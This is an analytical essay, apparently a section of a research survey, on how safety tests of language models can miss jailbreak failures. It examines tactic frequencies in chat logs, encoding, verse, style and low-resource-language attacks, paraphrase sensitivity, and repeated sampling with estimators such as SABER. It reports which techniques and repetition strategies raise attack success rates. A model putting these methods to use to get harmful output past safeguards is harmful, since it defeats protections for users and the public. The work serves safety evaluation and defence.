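*WildTeaming at Scale* is therefore good evidence that people use many different tactics, but much weaker evidence about which tactics cause the most harm. Its shares describe how often each tactic appears in this filtered set, not how often it succeeded on the models people were using.

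### Broad families of attack

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) grouped attacks even more coarsely, into seven families of technique. In the study, 48 master's students in Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks ranged from eliciting gender bias to making the model reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, 185 of which succeeded, and the researchers labeled every dialogue by hand.

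At the level of attack families, the common ones clearly dominate. Impersonation and fictional scenarios, which form one family, appeared in 696 dialogues (51%) and in 105 of the successful ones (57%), so the family's success rate was slightly above average. Attacks that give the model conflicting goals appeared in 46% of dialogues.

These shares overlap, since most dialogues have more than one label. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, far more than the number of dialogues, so we can't add the top families' shares to get the size of the head. We also can't conclude that impersonation caused all 105 successes in which it appeared.

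The overlap also makes jailbreaks look more concentrated in the 51% figure than in the tactic shares from the chat logs, though they may not be. "Fictitious scenario" was only 15.5% of the tactics in *WildTeaming at Scale*, but prompts had about six tactics each, so it would appear in about 65% of prompts if tactics were combined at random. The difference between 15.5% and 51% may come mostly from counting tactics in one case and whole dialogues in the other.

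In the students' data, the most common categories also make up a smaller share when the categories are narrower. Role play, the most frequent single technique in combined attacks, appeared in 331 dialogues, or 24% of the total. DAN, which had more users than any of the other six copied prompts in WildChat, appeared in only 22 dialogues. In another 110 dialogues, the students simply asked without using any technique, which worked seven times.

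The exercise shows what a group of classmates tried on a weak model in two hours. People who choose their own targets and can spend weeks on an attack may use a different mix of jailbreaks. The exercise also took place after many jailbreaks had become well known, and the students could use text they had found elsewhere, including triggers that researchers had generated automatically.

### Repetition in ordinary use

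Some prompts also recur often in real traffic, though programs send some of them. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, which left 384,336, so about one in five was a repeat. The remaining set still includes one copy from each repeated group, so fewer than 80% of the original conversations had no near-duplicate. *SCALM* found more variety in the MOSS and LMSYS collections, where over 90% of queries had no match, although the two studies defined a match differently.

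*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) started with 3.2 million conversations from a larger version of the log and found 2.3 million unique prompts after removing duplicates and blanks. Since most conversations contain at least one prompt, more than a quarter of the prompts must have been repeats or empty. On inspection, most of the longest prompts were jailbreak attempts, coding requests or writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text.

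Many of the repeats come from automated tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes large families of nearly identical prompts from programs that generate images or label data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) traces huge spikes late in the log to templates for tasks such as translation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found high duplication within each month on Chatbot Arena and substantial repetition from one month to the next.

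Use is also concentrated in a small number of addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks because they had more than 161 conversations or covered too many countries, states or languages. These made up 0.17% of all addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the total. We can't conclude that they were 3,099 very active people, since one address might belong to a university or a program. The remaining addresses averaged about 1.4 conversations each.

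The clearest data on individual people come from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where Hicke and Tomlinson could identify users by their accounts and cookies. Most people used it on only a few days, while a small group used it on many. The researchers also sorted English-interface conversations from April to September 2024 into nine types of task. Simple factual lookups made up 62% of these conversations at the start and 49% at the end. In WildChat, lookups fell from 32% to 17%, and generating text rose from 23% to 55%. One broad type of task can therefore make up half of the traffic on either service, though the type differs between them.

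This repetition affects how researchers build test sets from logs. To avoid filling a sample with near-copies, *Would this change your answer?* grouped prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. That makes sense if the aim is variety, but a test built this way gives rare prompts more weight than they have in real traffic, whereas the long-tail argument assumes testers give them less. For similar reasons, *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* dropped prompts that were very long or began with a known jailbreak. A safety test that reused the cleaned sample would contain fewer of the most copied attacks.

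### Which grouping is useful

As expected, the head grows as the categories get broader:

| What counts as one kind | Source | Head | Head's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Zhao and colleagues | 7 copied prompts | About 3% of flagged answers |
| Narrow tactic | *WildTeaming at Scale* | 20 of 5,688 clusters | About 26% of tactics |
| Broad tactic | *WildTeaming at Scale* | 15 tactics | About 77% of tactics, if the shares refer to all instances |
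| Family | Giarrusso and colleagues | 1 of 7 families | 51% of attack dialogues and 57% of successful ones |

The rows measure different things, so the table doesn't show a single distribution at four levels of detail.

Broad families of jailbreaks aren't useful for judging a test because they don't predict how often a prompt succeeds. Several of WildChat's copied prompts ask the model to take on a persona, which would put them in the impersonation family, but their success rates vary widely. DAN succeeded about 16% of the time and Narotica 62%, so a tester who tried only DAN might have concluded that persona prompts were a modest problem.

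Grouping jailbreaks by exact wording is too narrow, though. Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan are different texts with the same evident purpose, and their success rates are 62%, 68% and 66%, so testing any one of them would have given a good idea of how the other two would perform. Together they produced about 81% of the flagged answers from the seven prompts. The most useful categories are probably broader than a single text but narrower than a whole family, and they may need to include what the user is asking for as well as the trick. None of these studies sorts a full log that way, so it is unknown what share of successful jailbreaks comes from rare kinds when the grouping is one that predicts failure.

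## Whether unusual wording makes models fail more often

The long-tail argument holds only if models fail on rare prompts at least as often as on common ones. There is good reason to expect this, but also reason to expect the opposite once the wording becomes strange enough.

### Gaps in safety training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that safety training therefore covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining, so a model may be able to follow a harmful request written in a form it never learned to refuse. They called this "mismatched generalization".

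Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it in pretraining, but safety training probably includes few harmful requests written in it. The researchers tested 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming and labeled the answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with one of the 32 in plain English and with 11 when they were encoded in Base64. For Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the number rose from zero to 12.

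This explanation is about what safety training covered, which can differ from what people commonly send. The same experiment included a role-play prompt that was among the most popular on a jailbreak-sharing site in April 2023. With GPT-4, it worked on 24 of the 32 requests, more than twice as many as the more obscure Base64 prompt. With Claude, it worked on none, fewer than Base64, apparently because Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. We should expect rare wording to cause more failures only if developers have already trained their models to resist the common wording.

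Wei and colleagues also described a cause of failure, "competing objectives", that doesn't depend on unusual input. A prompt in ordinary English can put the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse.

The evidence for a coverage gap is indirect, because the researchers couldn't see either company's safety training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats the explanation and hypothesizes that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination. *Jailbroken* had already found combinations very effective, and the best one worked on 30 of the 32 requests with GPT-4. If that holds for newer models, combining familiar tactics in an unusual way could be more dangerous than using an unfamiliar tactic alone.

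### When the model can't follow the request

A model can't give harmful help with a request it doesn't understand. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, complied with only one of the 32 requests in Base64 and refused two. Wei and colleagues labeled the other 29 answers "unclear", meaning the model didn't understand the prompt or answered off topic. GPT-4 had the same trouble with ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with another. It complied with five requests, refused seven, and gave unclear answers to the other 20. *StructTransform* (2025) also notes that some restructured prompts fail because the model can't understand them, not because it refuses.

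The two effects can be combined in one formula. Let u be the chance that the model understands a prompt well enough to answer it usefully, and s the chance that it refuses a prompt it understands. The per-prompt failure probability p is then

p = u(1 − s)

Suppose the chatbot that must never name the murderer always understands a direct question and refuses it 99% of the time, so it fails 1% of the time. If a reader asks in verse, it understands 90% of the requests and refuses 80% of those, so it fails 18% of the time. If the reader invents a cipher, it understands only 5% of the requests and refuses 20% of those, so it fails 4% of the time. These made-up numbers show how the failure rate could rise as wording becomes less familiar, then fall once the chatbot understands few of the requests.

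The failure rate would peak at a different level of unusual wording for each model. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to Base64 prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo because GPT-4 could read them.

### Twenty-five ways to ask the same thing

Wording can have a large effect even when it isn't unusual. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. None of the requests used a jailbreak. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, without asking it to make them more likely to succeed. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases.

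The researchers then estimated how likely each wording was to make the model fail, using importance sampling to measure probabilities too small for ordinary sampling to detect. They scored answers with a model trained to judge how much an answer helps with a harmful request, and counted scores of at least 0.75 out of 1 as harmful.

Ordinary paraphrases changed the estimated probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated failure probability of five in a trillion with the original wording and 0.15% with the worst paraphrase. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero to 14%. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

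Angell and colleagues confirmed the pattern with ordinary sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its worst paraphrase. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

But these comparisons set a single original against the worst of 25 paraphrases, which would make paraphrasing look dangerous even if it had no effect on average. If the original were no safer or riskier than a typical paraphrase, one of the 25 paraphrases would still be the worst of the 26 wordings 96% of the time. The gap could also be large. If the logarithm of the failure probability followed a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to a factor of ten, the worst of 25 wordings would typically be about 90 times as likely to cause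 a failure as the middle one. The experiment shows that these models are very sensitive to wording, but these comparisons don't show that paraphrases are worse than the originals on average.

The results also don't show that rarer wording makes models fail more often, because Angell and colleagues didn't measure how common each wording is. For the request about gender, the paraphrase that Phi-4 handled worst used the everyday verb "belittle" and was one word shorter than the original. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning slightly. For example, the one that Qwen handled worst replaced "make someone feel inferior" with "degrade", which is arguably a different request.

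This sensitivity is still a problem for anyone who tests each request in only one wording. If people used all 26 wordings of the gender request equally often, Qwen's average failure rate would be at least 0.5%, because the worst paraphrase alone contributes that much. Testing only the original wording would find almost no failures, while testing only the worst paraphrase would give a failure rate of 14%, up to 26 times the true average.

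Tests that record only whether a model refuses find much less variation. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4o refused 1,554 of 1,625 altered prompts and GPT-4.1 refused 1,562 of 1,649, or about 95% each. Most base prompts had the same outcome for every variant. This is consistent with the paraphrase experiment, because a change in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand would hardly show up in a test of this size. The type of content requested also mattered, as GPT-4o's refusals flipped 16% of the time for text related to ransomware but never for malware code.

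### Stranger attacks don't always work better

If stranger wording always worked better, attacks that disguise the text should have the highest success rate. In the exercise where 48 students attacked a small Italian model, they had the lowest of the seven families that Giarrusso and colleagues defined:

| Family | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (building up misleading context) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
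| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation (claiming special authority) | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |

Encoding and obfuscation worked only slightly more often than asking with no technique, which worked 6.4% of the time. With so few successes, that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom families is also uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (roughly 13% to 23% for data poisoning and 5% to 15% for encoding) and many dialogues count toward more than one family.

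The encoding family includes misspellings, paraphrases and less common languages as well as codes. A small model may also have been unable to read some of the disguised requests. The results are therefore evidence against a simple rule that stranger wording works better for attackers, but they don't show that unusual wording is harmless.

Trigger phrases that other researchers had found by automated search worked in 12 of 51 dialogues (23.5%), higher than the rate for any of the seven attack families. Such triggers can look very odd, but the search had already discarded equally odd candidates that didn't work. Their success rate therefore reflects the effort spent finding them more than their rarity.

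### Less common languages

Of the kinds of unusual wording studied in this research, language comes closest to having a measured scale of rarity. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 572 harmful requests in each language and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was a refusal. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that made up more than 1% of the collection, 78.9% in those that made up 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in those that made up less than 0.1%, such as Swahili and Khmer.

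The drop varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6% in the most common group of languages to 28.8% in the least common, while the rate for Google's Gemma-2-9B fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%.

Aziz and colleagues also found that a pattern of activity inside the models distinguishing harmful from harmless requests in common languages still distinguished them in rare ones. But the pattern was weaker in rare languages, so it was less likely to reach the level at which the model refuses. Safety training seems to carry over partly to rare languages.

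These refusal rates don't measure how often the models gave useful harmful answers. On a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%, the three models scored only 23% to 35% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. A model this weak in a language may fail to refuse a harmful request but still give a useless answer. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful.

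Low-resource languages would need a substantial share of traffic to cause most failures, even if every answer that wasn't a refusal were harmful. The models failed to refuse 56.1% of harmful requests in these languages and 12.1% in the most common ones. If we consider only these two groups, low-resource languages would have to account for about 18% of harmful requests to produce most of the unrefused ones. In WildChat, all languages other than English, Chinese and Russian make up only 22% of turns, and many of those languages are common on the web. The WildChat figures cover all messages, not just harmful ones, but they suggest that the real share is well below 18%.

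The choice of judge can also change the result. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that, according to a baseline judge, models refused unsafe prompts less often in most of the ten African languages tested than in English translation. The researchers' own judge measured higher refusal rates in the African languages, possibly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

Mixing languages within a sentence is a more unusual way to write. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated one part of each of 190 harmful requests, either the part that asks for something or the part that describes the harmful content, and left the rest in English. Both versions mix the same two languages, so they are about equally odd. Translating one part instead of the other changed Mistral Small 4's refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points when the second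 language was Spanish. For GPT-5.4-mini, the differences were under 2 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the main judge of the answers. On 185 answers that people also labelled, the judges matched the human labels more often on refusal than on harmfulness.

### Verse, scholarship and politeness

Changes in style have produced some of the largest increases in failure rates. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests as poems and sent both versions to 25 models. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied one model closely to find out why poems worked. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tried five other styles, including imitations of medieval theology and stream-of-consciousness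 writing.

| Source | Change to the request | Models | Harmful requests | Judge | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Low-resource language | 3 | 572 per language | GPT-4o-mini | 12.1% not refused | 56.1% not refused |
| Bisconti and colleagues | Verse | 25 | 1,200 | Majority of 3 models | 8.1% unsafe | 43.1% unsafe |
| Sorokoletova and colleagues | Verse | 1 (Qwen3-14B) | About 1,200 | 3 models, with human checks | 10.4% unsafe | 46.9% unsafe |
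| Galisai and colleagues | Five literary or scholarly styles | 31 | 7,047 test items in total | Majority of 3 models | 3.8% unsafe | 36.8% to 64.7% unsafe, depending on style |

The last three results aren't independent. The research teams overlap, and all three began with requests from the same benchmark, MLCommons AILuminate.

How dangerous an unusual style is depends heavily on the model. With verse, unsafe answers rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they fell from 2.3% to 0.6%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may not understand the request in a poem, though they didn't test this.

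It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from verse being unusual. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose versions and tended to replace openly harmful words with metaphors. In 30 pairs of prompts, Sorokoletova and colleagues found that adding rhyme turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, each time because the rhyme required replacing a suspicious word. When they put the harmful words back into poems and took them out of the matching prose, the outcomes changed. Replacing words with fairly neutral ones did not change them.

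This fits the coverage explanation, since a model trained to refuse requests containing certain words might fail to refuse the same request without them. But a prompt can avoid those words without being rare. The model also recognized poetry, since a simple classifier could tell poems from prose almost perfectly using the model's internal attention patterns. The classifier was much worse at predicting which prompts would succeed.

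Tests of the other literary styles have a similar problem. Galisai and colleagues placed each rewritten request inside a template that gave the model an analytical task, such as interpreting the text. Because the task changed along with the style, it's unclear from their results how much of the effect came from unfamiliar writing and how much from competing objectives.

Ordinary styles can also make models fail more often. *Say It Differently* (2025) tested styles such as politeness and curiosity and found that rewriting requests in them raised jailbreak success rates by more than 50 percentage points in several cases. The increases were smaller for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. The paper attributes the increases to models learning to associate these styles with helpful answers, while safety training mostly uses neutral phrasing. Polite requests are common, so a gap in safety training can cause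 failures on common prompts as well as rare ones.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of rarity. To do that, researchers would need to keep the request fixed, vary how rare its wording is, and plot the failure probability against rarity.

Comparisons of unusual and ordinary wording should keep the request fixed, because people who write odd prompts often want something different from people who write ordinary ones. If many of the strangest prompts in a chat log are jailbreak attempts, those prompts will produce more harmful answers than average even if their wording makes no difference.

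The researchers would also have to control for prompt length and for the effort spent searching for prompts that work. They could add harmless text to the ordinary versions to make them as long as the unusual ones. They should write all the wordings before testing any of them and report every result, because if they kept only the prompts that worked, the results would reflect how hard they searched. They should also vary the use of openly harmful words separately from the rarity of the wording.

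Researchers could check whether the model understands each wording by pairing every harmful request with a harmless one in the same style. For the detective chatbot, they could pair a verse asking for the murderer's name with a similar verse asking for the detective's. If the chatbot can't answer the second, its failure to answer the first is weak evidence that it is safe. The judge should record refusals, harmful answers and useless answers separately.

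Measuring rarity is the hardest part of answering this question. Perplexity, a score of how unlikely a text is according to a model, is easy to compute. However, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that a prompt's perplexity only weakly predicted whether an attack would fail, except at very high values. The study's prompts came from a system trained to find successful attacks, so they don't show how ordinary wordings of the same request would compare.

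Perplexity may also differ from how often people send a prompt. A poem can have low perplexity for a model trained on thousands of poems, even if users almost never write requests in verse. The long-tail argument is about how often prompts appear in traffic, so testing it requires usage logs. Testing the coverage explanation requires the safety training data, to measure how similar a prompt is to it. Developers are in the best position to run this experiment because they have both.

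The slope of the curve of failure rate against rarity would show how much rarity matters. Even a fairly gentle rise can mean that rare prompts account for most failures. If the curve rose and then fell, the share of failures from rare prompts would depend on how many people send prompts near the peak.

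## Rare failures on common prompts

Safety tests can miss failures on ordinary prompts, not just on unusually worded ones. A model may fail on an ordinary prompt so rarely that a tester who tries it once sees a refusal.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At 1.0, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At zero, it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gives almost the same answer every time. Chatbots usually run at a temperature above zero, so each prompt has a probability of failure instead of a fixed result.

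Suppose 50,000 readers a month ask the detective chatbot outright who the murderer is, and it gives the ending away once in 1,000 answers. About 50 readers a month would then learn the ending from the most common prompt, but a tester who asked once would almost certainly see a refusal.

A failure can therefore come from a rare prompt or from a rare answer to a common prompt, and a single failure in a log doesn't show which. If a reader asks in verse and gets the ending, the verse may have made the chatbot more likely to fail. But the reader may also have received a one-in-a-thousand answer that the direct question would have produced just as often.

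### The chance of at least one failure

If a prompt has failure probability p, the chance that one answer is harmless is 1 − p. If the answers are independent, the chance that k of them are all harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one failure in k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a probability p = 0.001 of failure, the chance of at least one failure in k = 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the average number of failures is one. An attacker would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of success. A tester who drew 100 answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

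The formula assumes that p stays the same from one try to the next. That is reasonable if each try starts a new conversation, but not if someone keeps asking in the same one, because the earlier refusals become part of the prompt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) also note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the formula does not necessarily apply to attacks that adapt to the model's previous answers.

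### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues, whose paraphrase experiment showed how much wording matters, also measured what happens when the wording stays the same. They sent five models the 313 plain StrongREJECT requests and drew 10,000 answers to each at a temperature of 1.0. They compared the results with a single greedy answer to each request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
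|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of tries also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers per request.

The percentages show that a model can refuse nearly every request in a single-answer test and still have a small chance of complying with most of them. All five models are small, with publicly available weights, and none reasons at length before answering, so the percentages aren't estimates for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

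The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. If each of those requests had produced exactly one harmful answer, only 0.0074% of all answers would have been harmful. The true share was probably higher, since 11% of requests in the researchers' smaller check produced a harmful answer within 100 tries, but it could still be far below 74%.

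A tester who draws one random answer to each of many prompts will still measure the overall rate of harmful answers correctly on average, however rare they are. If 10,000 prompts each produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, the tester should see about ten failures, which gives the right rate of 0.1%. But the test can't show which other prompts could have failed, or how likely an attacker is to succeed by asking again.

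A test that uses greedy decoding can miss failures no matter how large it is. A prompt that gets a harmful answer in 10% of samples may get a refusal every time under greedy decoding. This may explain some of the gap between the two columns, since the researchers changed the temperature as well as the number of answers.

Judges' mistakes also add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 tries. The judge probably did better than this on Olmo-3-7B, because even if every flag on that model were a mistake, an error rate of about one in 50,000, spread evenly over the requests, would produce the 17.9%. The judge could still have made mistakes more often on the other models' answers.

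Nguyen and colleagues show that the measured success rate can depend heavily on how answers are judged. They asked Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A check for common refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, because it counted any answer without such a phrase, including incoherent text. A trained classifier found at least one success for 80% of the requests, a language model with more detailed grading instructions for 50%, and an informal reading by hand for about 42%. With a single answer per request, all three automated judges had found no successes, so repetition raised the rate from zero to at least 50% under each of them.

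### Predicting many tries from few

Testers can rarely collect 10,000 answers per request, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that measured jailbreak success rises as testers draw more answers, but each additional answer adds less. We would expect this if requests differ in difficulty, because the easy ones succeed early and only the hard ones remain.

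How quickly this happens depends on how failure probability is spread across requests, as well as on its average. Suppose 100 requests have an average failure probability of 1%. If each one fails 1% of the time, about 63% of them will have failed at least once after 100 tries each. If one request always fails and the other 99 never do, only 1% will have failed, no matter how many times they are tried.

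*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how failure probabilities vary between requests. Its method, SABER, assumes that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A small α means that many requests have failure probabilities close to zero.

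The method has three steps. The tester tries each request n times and counts the successes, then finds the α and β that best fit those counts. If Aₙ is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in n tries, the predicted share for a larger number of tries N is

A_N ≈ 1 − (1 − Aₙ)(n/N)ᵅ

For example, suppose 70% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Increasing the number of tries to 1,000 divides the remaining 30% by 10 to the power 0.4, or about 2.5. That leaves 12% still failing, so the predicted success rate is 88%.

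A simpler method would use each request's observed success rate, but this would give a request with no successes in 100 tries a success rate of zero. A request with a true success probability of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. (The introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors listed in the paper average 1.66.) The largest error was about 6 points (82.5% predicted, 88.6% measured). They also estimated how many tries an attack would need to succeed on 95% of requests. In three cases, they predicted 466 tries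 (484 measured), 382 (320 measured) and 197 (223 measured).

The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalization worked less often on the first try than a model trained to write attacks. Within 15 tries, the random changes had worked on more requests than the trained model had.

SABER doesn't separate rare prompts from rare answers, though. Each try can use a new attack prompt as well as a new answer and a new judgment, so a high predicted rate could come from either or both. The basic formula also assumes that every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which some requests never do, but 100 refusals aren't enough to tell a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a million tries.

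Findings also differ on how success rates rise with the number of tries. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that they roughly follow a power law, and SABER gives a statistical reason for one. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) also found slow, power-law progress on plain requests, and attributes it to some requests almost never succeeding. When an added attack string gave even those requests some chance of success, the share that had never succeeded fell exponentially with the number of tries.

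*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that no fixed power law holds, because the share of requests that have never failed falls faster and faster as tries increase. Biroli suspects that the exponential fall comes from small test sets. Once only the hardest request remains, its chance of surviving falls exponentially, as it does for any single prompt. In tests on two Qwen models, Biroli fitted a different curve to at most 100 altered versions of each request to predict the results for 10,000. The predicted share of surviving requests was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for Feng and colleagues' SABER curve. On the smaller model, the two curves were equally accurate up to about 300 tries, so SABER may be adequate for short extrapolations and less reliable for long ones.

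Those measurements depend on the judge too. People who checked a sample of the smaller model's answers without knowing the judges' verdicts rated as harmful only 14% of the answers one automated judge had flagged, compared with 79% of those flagged by another. Biroli's curve fitted both judges' results, but a good fit doesn't show that the measured failure rates are correct.

### Missing prompts and missing repetitions

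Some failures that seem to come from prompts the testers missed may have come from prompts they tried too few times. If an automated attack rewrites a request hundreds of times and samples an answer each time, it may succeed because it found an unusual prompt or because it had hundreds of chances to get a rare answer.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, separated the two effects by drawing the same number of answers to the prompt used at each step of an attack. If an attack finds better prompts, its later prompts should succeed more often than its first. Of the five attack methods they tested, only one consistently produced clearly better prompts, and a second did so to a lesser extent. One of the other three started from handwritten jailbreaks that already worked well on two of the models, so it had little room to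 improve on those models.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, compared prompt search with repetition more directly. On Qwen2.5-7B, five prompt-search methods succeeded on 15% to 48% of harmful requests when the researchers judged one answer to each prompt. Drawing 16 answers to each unchanged request succeeded on 49%. The comparison favors repetition, which had 16 chances at the final stage instead of one. Drawing more answers to the prompts found by three of the search methods raised those methods' success rates too.

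Hajra and colleagues also looked for a more efficient way to find rare answers, since most repeated answers are nearly identical refusals. Their method begins with 1,024 short answers to the same prompt, keeps a smaller set of fluent answers that differ in meaning, extends those, and repeats the selection until 16 or 64 full answers remain. They tested it on four open models and four sets of harmful requests. With 16 final answers, it succeeded on 83% of requests on average, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary random answers. With 64, the figures were 96% and 70%.

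The method behind these higher rates deliberately picks unusual answers from a much larger pool, so 16 of its answers aren't comparable to 16 that a chatbot would give its users. It shows that harmful answers to a prompt exist, not how often users would see them. That is still useful to developers. When the researchers trained a model to avoid the harmful answers they had found, its attack success rate under 64 ordinary tries fell from 75% to 24%. Training on harmful answers from ordinary sampling reduced it only to 36%.

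Repeating a plain request can't always replace improving the prompt. For Qwen3-32B, a larger model, Hajra and colleagues got harmful answers to 15% of plain requests after 64 tries and 56% after 1,024. Adding a short, well-known suffix raised the 64-try figure to 99%. With the suffix, a single greedy answer succeeded on 64% of requests, so the suffix had a large effect on its own, and repetition added to it. Beyer and colleagues found something similar with Llama-3.1-8B. Sampling 1,000 answers to each plain request succeeded on 65% of requests, while sampling 50 answers to each optimized prompt succeeded on 84%.

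Biroli's model suggests that an attacker with a fixed number of tries would at first gain about as much from drawing another answer to the same altered prompt as from altering the prompt again. Repeating the same prompt starts to help less after roughly 2 answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 15 for Google's Gemma-2-9B. These numbers come mostly from adding random noise to the language models' internal representations of the prompt, which ordinary users can't do, so the numbers may not apply to natural rewording.

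When an unusual prompt causes a failure, developers can check whether the wording made the failure more likely by running the prompt many times alongside a common version of the same request. Suppose a tester asked the detective chatbot directly once and got a refusal, and a reader later got the ending by asking in verse. The tester could send both prompts 10,000 times, each in a new conversation. If the verse gives away the ending 1,800 times and the direct question 10 times, the original test should have included verse. If the counts are 12 and 10, the tester should have repeated the direct question many more times. The direct question would then account for most of the leaked endings, because far more readers ask it, even though the first leak anyone noticed came from a request in verse.

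## How the choice of test prompts changes the measured failure rate

Testers can try only a small share of the prompts people might send, so the failure rate they measure depends on which prompts they pick. The simplest method is to draw prompts at random from real traffic, with each equally likely to be picked.

### Random samples of traffic

A random sample of traffic includes rare prompts roughly in proportion to their combined share. Suppose each rare kind of prompt accounts for less than a millionth of traffic, but rare kinds together make up 40% of it. In a random sample of 10,000 prompts, about 4,000 will be of rare kinds. Most rare kinds won't appear in the sample, but the ones that do are representative of the rest.

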